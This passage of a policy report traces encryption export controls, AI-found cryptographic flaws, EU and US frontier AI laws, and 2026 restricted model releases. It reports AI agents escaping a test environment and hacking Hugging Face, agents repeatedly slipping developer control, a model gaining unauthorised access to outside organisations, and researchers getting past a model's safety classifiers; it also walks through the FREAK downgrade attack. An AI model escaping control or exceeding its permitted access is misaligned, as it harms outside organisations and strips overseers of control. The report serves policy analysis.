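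The rules also failed to stop people from exporting encryption code in print. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but would need a licence to export the same programs on a floppy disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the program text that people can read, as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned some 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program without breaking American law. Protesters also wore T-shirts with encryption code on them.

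Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code as speech. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they did. The case put pressure on the government but produced no binding precedent from the appeals court.

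Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American companies could not export. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

In 1996 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Most of its members had security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss the conclusion as uninformed. That November President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the government dropped that approach and allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Some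 paperwork is still required, but the government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from spreading.

### What the controls cost

Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still get it. Those users were probably the people the NSA worried about most. The controls worked better on ordinary customers, who used whatever came with their software.

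American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. In 1998 Erik Olbeter and Christopher Hamilton of the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the policy would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The range is wide because they had to guess about sales that had not happened. Vermeer adds that the export rules also slowed the adoption of encryption within the United States, which left Americans easier to hack.

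Some of the damage appeared much later. To comply with the rules, programmers had built weak "export-grade" options into the software that secures websites. Many servers still had them in 2015, when researchers announced an attack called FREAK. It worked as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection, and an attacker on the same network changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
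2. The website sends a weak 512-bit public key. Because of a bug, the browser accepts it without having asked for it.
3. The attacker works out the matching private key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.
4. Many websites kept using the same weak key for a long time, so the attacker can now read and alter their visitors' connections.

(Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table because there are faster ways to break them than trying every number.)

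When researchers announced the attack, more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates still offered the weak option, 15 years after the law had stopped requiring it. A second attack, Logjam, exploited another export-grade option two months later. In 2023 researchers reported a similar weakness in TETRA, a radio system that police and emergency services use in many countries.

### Why encryption escaped, and why that was affordable

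The IAEA can weigh plutonium, and someone who steals a bomb design still has to find the material. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program already has the finished product and can duplicate it for free, and the original owner may never know. The same is true of an AI model's trained parameters once its developer has released them.

Easy copying alone might not have defeated the controls. Banks, hospitals and online shops also needed strong encryption, so each year more American businesses had a reason to oppose the government. Unlike nuclear weapons, encryption did not frighten most people. Officials worried about losing wiretaps, while their opponents worried about theft and surveillance. The earlier agreement between the NSA and academics had also largely broken down.

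The feared disaster did not follow. In 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh warned Congress that drug lords, spies and terrorists would communicate with impunity. American courts began reporting in 2000 how often encryption got in the way of wiretaps, but the first cases in which it kept police from reading intercepted messages appeared in the report for 2012. Such cases have since become much more common, and the public does not know what the NSA lost abroad, but there is no sign of a catastrophe.

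If the danger had been greater, even partly effective controls might have been worth keeping. Suppose strong encryption had carried the same risk as the earlier hypothetical technology B, 1,000 expected deaths a year. Controls that removed the risk for ten years would have saved 10,000 expected lives. At a cost of $100 billion, that is $10 million per life. If the controls removed only a tenth of the risk, the cost would be $100 million per life, which is expensive but not absurd for reducing a small chance of losing ten million people.

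Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use the encryption controls as a warning about AI. They argue that when a danger has not yet appeared, governments should not default to "extraordinary" measures, which restrict people who have done no harm. They also consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and would rather invest in resilience. The history of encryption supports their view that something people can copy is hard to control. It is weaker evidence about how much a society should sacrifice to delay a danger, because the danger from encryption turned out to be modest.

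### A flaw in something everyone already uses

Encryption now protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps secure cars and power grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Governments therefore have the new problem of how to repair it when someone discovers a weakness.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there all along. The companies told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

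The public had learned of the discoveries three days earlier, when the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed them. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

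Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

### Why a replacement was ready

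The replacement existed because cryptographers had been preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the main public-key systems. Nobody had built one that large, but NIST asked cryptographers for alternatives in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new algorithms, which rely on different mathematics, do not share the newly found weaknesses.

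The government was already planning the move when it announced the discoveries. President Trump had signed an order in June 2026 to speed it up, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach in October. After the disclosures, Anthropic and OpenAI moved the migration of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027. The British agency kept its end-of-2030 target for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse said that such deadlines "aren't optional".

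Most people will not have to do anything to move to post-quantum encryption. A browser and a website agree on an algorithm each time they connect, so they can switch as soon as both have the right software. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and automatic updates will extend it further. Older machines that nobody updates will take longer.

The FREAK attack showed that operators who add a better algorithm must also remove the old one, because an attacker may be able to force a connection back to it. In its guidance, the NSA therefore tells operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that many websites use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

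An update cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA's advisory, which Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces, warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem, which also gives a rough measure of how much traffic is at risk:

years of exposed traffic = years to migrate + years the data must stay secret − years until attackers can read it

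Suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for seven years and attackers will be able to read them ten years from now. If the hospital takes five years to migrate, messages sent in the last two of those years will be exposed. Migrating within three years would prevent this.

The new algorithms might have flaws of their own. On November 30 Anthropic published a separate result, a quantum attack on lattice problems related to those behind some of NIST's new standards. It had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier so that they could publish their assessment on the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs vastly more computation against the standards than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The cryptographers expect the attack to improve, but they recommend continuing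 the move to the new algorithms because quantum computers could break the old systems much more easily. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5 percent chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 percent. The group also wants systems that let operators replace an algorithm quickly.

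### How long the secret can last

Security researchers commonly report a software bug privately and publish the details once a fix is available. This works well when one company can fix its product in a few weeks. But replacing an algorithm takes years because thousands of organisations have to act, and attackers may find the weakness before they finish. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to make two different files with the same fingerprint under MD5, a method that software used to check digital signatures. Eight years later, the Flame spyware used a weakness of this kind to pass itself off as a genuine Microsoft update.

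Secrecy also makes the repair harder to organise. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government will not tell people which encryption is weak, and that upgrading computer systems in a panic is expensive. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. His objection has force because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of these purposes a secret serves. But naming the algorithm would also show attackers where to look.

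The NSA is now considering restrictions on the research itself. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, the agency may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and require companies to show it significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The restrictions would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make such decisions. Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans cannot.

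The NSA has a better case than it had in the 1990s, because the companies and the government agree that the danger is real, and fewer organisations can run the most capable AI models than could copy PGP. But secrecy has to last until the repair is finished. One of the sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, foreign researchers could find the same weaknesses years before Britain's deadline at the end of 2030.

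## Rules for the most capable AI models in Europe, California and New York

The American encryption controls of the 1990s covered almost every strong encryption product sold abroad, regardless of the buyer. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are more selective. They leave most uses of AI unregulated, or regulate them according to their purpose, and add stricter duties for the few companies that train the largest models. All three laws identify those models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

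### Europe's rules for uses and for models

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The original plan sorted AI systems only by their use, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to screen job applicants. ChatGPT appeared while the EU was still negotiating, and lawmakers added rules for the models themselves.

| Target | Main rule | Applies from |
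|---|---|---|
| Banned uses, such as scoring people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights | Prohibition | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Risk management, records and human oversight | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | The same | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell users about the AI, label the content | August 2026 |
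| All general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | August 2025 |

Other uses, such as spam filters, carry no new duties. The later dates come from a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), from December 2, 2026 the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

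In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for such harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users.

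### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act tells providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but says little about how. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks a provider to do the following:

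1. Write a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks, and send it to the Commission's AI Office.
2. Identify the risks of each model. Every provider must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. Test the model, in most cases with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
4. Compare the results with tiers of capability that it defined in advance, allowing a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
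5. Add safeguards, and protect the model's parameters from thieves and disloyal employees.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.
7. Monitor the model afterwards and report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

The fourth step is the weakest. In 1852, a boiler inspector compared the pressure with Congress's legal limit of 110 psi. The AI Office has to use limits that each developer chose for its own models, though it can object to them. There is no agreement on better limits, so the Code in effect asks companies to propose and defend their own.

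### What the EU has enforced

Providers of general-purpose models had a year to comply before the Commission could punish them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and order changes. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model or order the provider to withdraw or recall it.

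The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, its "first tool of choice" according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Formal action began on August 24, when the office sent its first requests for information (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

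The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and then a fine for not replying.

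Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews.

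Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI models were experimental. If the exemption applies, the EU's strictest tier of rules does not cover a model during research and testing, when its developer knows least about it.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

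### California's definition of a catastrophe

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

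- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The phrase "single incident" may cause trouble. If agents running on one model stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but the law leaves unclear whether that would be one incident or 10,000.

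California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent danger to life, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must regularly send the state a summary of any risks they find in their internal use of models. They face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The law sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers.

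Under California's SB 53, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks what they say. The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence, since rules written too early might entrench bad policies. But Governor Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", and *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check companies' claims, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

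### The hack that did not count

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

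California decided that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model or the theft of a model's parameters is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts without an injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

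Late amendments to the bill limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The narrower definition spares companies from reporting trivial failures, but it also excludes near misses, which are most of the evidence anyone can hope to have about a rare catastrophe before it happens. The EU's Code is better in this respect because its reporting rules cover serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

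In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation that month, served a subpoena in September and sued the company in November. The front page of his complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Those two laws are much older than SB 53 and apply to any business. Nuisance law also lets a court order a company to end a danger, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for fines.

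Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of other incidents (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled yet on these claims.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the rest of SB 53 works, because incident reports are confidential and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

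### New York's version

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. It also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face hack would probably not have counted as one in New York either.

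New York gives developers less time to report an incident: 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe that it happened. Penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*).

Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and help pay for the office. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office does not have to approve the model, as it would under a licensing system.

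Illinois has passed a similar law, and Michigan and Massachusetts have considered bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Congress could still override the state laws.

The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of revenue.

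### The same danger on either side of a threshold

A common estimate of training computation is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Suppose that this model can give expert-level help to someone making a pathogen, and that its developer has no other model. The table shows what the developer would owe, and how its duties would change if it had used more computation to reach the same capability.

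| Training computation | Developer's revenue | European Union | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Any | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary | Nothing |
| 9 × 10^25 FLOP | Any | All systemic-risk duties | Nothing |
| 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | $490 million | All systemic-risk duties | Short report, incident reports, no misleading statements, and no penalties |
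| 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | $510 million | All systemic-risk duties | Also a safety framework and risk summaries, with penalties |

The danger is the same in every row. In the first row, the Commission could still designate the model, but it would have to find out what the model can do, and the basic duties do not include testing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. The Act's rules on uses would not help either, because they rely on high-risk uses being registered, and someone making a pathogen would not register.

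A company that alters someone else's model can stay below every threshold. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the company as a provider only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A third is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model in the table, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that. In New York, companies that only use, host or build on others' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California counts only computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The start-up in the earlier liability example, which stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model, would therefore have no obligations under any of the three stricter tiers.

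### Why a fixed threshold weakens

If the computation needed for a given capability halves at a steady rate as developers find better methods, then

months until a capability drops below the threshold = halving time × log2(computation first needed ÷ threshold)

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the computation needed to achieve it halves every eight months. A new developer could train a model with that capability using less computation than the American threshold after 8 months, and less than the European one after about 35.

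Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more developers cross the thresholds with models that are no longer exceptional. Lowering a threshold to keep covering models with the dangerous capability would bring in these developers even faster. Eventually the strict tier would cover much of the industry, and the regulator would have too many models to examine.

Training computation also excludes the computation used to run a model. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model breaks into a certain network in 2 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. If an attacker lets it try 100 times, the chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. At 100,000 tokens per attempt and two operations per parameter for each token, the hundred attempts take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the computation used in training. None of the thresholds would reflect the increase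 in the attacker's chance of success from 2 to 87 percent.

Developers can also avoid the rules through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The original RAISE Act covered some models distilled from frontier models, but the amended definition does not mention them.

The EU can revise its threshold faster than California can. The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or member states object. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. By contrast, the agency that wrote the recombinant DNA rules of the 1970s could also rewrite them, which let the rules adapt quickly.

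### Whether to regulate uses, models or firms

Some legal scholars think general-purpose models are the wrong thing to regulate. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that one model can write children's stories, draft contracts and judge loan applications. The risks of these uses have little in common, so a rule for the model has to rely on technical properties such as computation, which are poor indicators of any particular harm. Testing a model on its own is also a limited guide to harm, because much depends on who uses the model, with what tools and under whose supervision.

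Rules based on technical definitions also encourage people to find ways around them. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules for crops altered with recombinant DNA, which led seed producers to use chemicals and radiation instead. These methods cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their consequences, and strengthening other barriers to harm, such as the screening of DNA orders.

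The Hugging Face attack shows the limits of this approach. The models were still in testing, so they had no customers and no declared use to regulate. Only OpenAI could have contained the agents before they reached the internet, and only OpenAI had full records of what they did. Thefts of unreleased models and dangers from a company's internal use raise the same difficulty. (Having access to the evidence was not enough, of course, given that OpenAI found out from its victim.)

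Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort, under three conditions. Regulating uses must be demonstrably impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must exceed the harm. There is a good case that escaping agents meet the first condition. Bias in hiring does not, because an employer's decisions can be examined without knowing how much computation was used to build the software. Pathogens are an intermediate case, since suppliers can refuse some orders but not all. This favours a strict tier limited to a few dangers, which is roughly the aim of the American laws and the Code's list of four risks.

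In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. They suggested covering companies that spend very large amounts on AI research, whatever the size of any single model. Such a rule would not depend on how a company divides its computation between training and use, and it could address security, internal use and how managers make decisions.

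California and New York use revenue to decide which companies face heavier duties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to say who oversees systemic risk, who is responsible for managing it, who supports and monitors that management, and who provides assurance that it works. Providers must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

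Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell falls below the $500 million revenue threshold, even if its models are highly capable. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but it would miss a small company that had cheaply copied a larger one's results.

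## Restricted releases and federal controls in the United States in 2026

The laws of California and New York give officials no power to keep an AI model off the market. In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to take one off the market within hours, ten days after President Trump had signed an order that expressly did not require licensing. The model's developer, Anthropic, had voluntarily withheld an earlier version from the public that spring.

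### A model for selected organisations

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. Removing that ability would probably have made the model worse at ordinary work. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

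Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that run or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

Some outsiders approved of the restricted release, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos described a hopeful case in which the model was just one step beyond human ability and defenders could find and fix "a huge but finite pool of flaws". But if each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will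 need a new head start with every release.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. This brought the total to about 200. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack on that organisation alone could affect more than 100 million people. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

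### What the partners fixed

The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by May 22, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

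Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and reported its findings to the maintainers. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
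|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

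Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck published a bleaker count of 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent. Nobody had yet checked many of those findings, so the percentage understates how well maintainers dealt with the reports they received. Anthropic's own count may also be too low, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended. For each of the others, it posts a digital fingerprint that outsiders can later compare with the full details.

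Volunteers' limited time slowed repairs more than lack of access to the strongest model did. Companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. The companies could change their own code immediately, while volunteers had to check a stranger's report and then find time to write the patch.

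### Voluntary review under the June order

In April it was unclear whether the government would take up Anthropic's offer to help it evaluate Mythos Preview. By late May the White House had an executive order ready and had invited the heads of AI companies to the signing, but it abruptly postponed the event, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. An earlier draft had asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026, citing Politico), but the final version asks for up to 30 days.

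The order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
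3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access.

All of this is voluntary. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that a developer does not have to wait the full 30 days. But taking part may still help AI companies commercially, because they sell to federal agencies, banks and hospitals that care about security.

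Testing what a model can do has an advantage over the compute thresholds in European and state law, because a capability test can still identify a dangerous model if someone finds a way to train it with less compute. However, this test covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at hacking. Because the test is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold.

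### The public version and its blocked topics

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the safeguards against hacking. Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, went to everyone.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems, called classifiers, check each exchange with Fable 5. They flag requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and apparent attempts to distill the model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

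Anthropic knew that the filters would stop many harmless requests, and said they affected less than 5 percent of sessions on average. If 1 session in 10,000 were an attempt at misuse and the filters caught every one, interrupting 5 percent of sessions would stop 500 in every 10,000, 499 of them harmless. A DNA supplier can have an expert review each flagged order, but no company could do that for millions of conversations.

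At first, Anthropic did not tell users when the filter against distillation had switched them to the older model. AI researchers called this misleading, and Anthropic apologised and changed the practice on June 11, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

The release came surprisingly soon after June 2, when Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a public release. Seven days later it said it had them. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem. Participants in an outside contest had found no general way around the filters in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were ready.

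### Three days on the market

The government disagreed with that decision on Friday, June 12, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both new models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreigners in California as well as in Germany. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls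 and suggests that developers consider whether they need to verify users' identities.

Unlike the copies of PGP that spread in the 1990s, Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud providers controlled, so the company could withdraw it in one evening. That control made the order effective, but it also meant that a rule about foreigners cut off Americans' access too.

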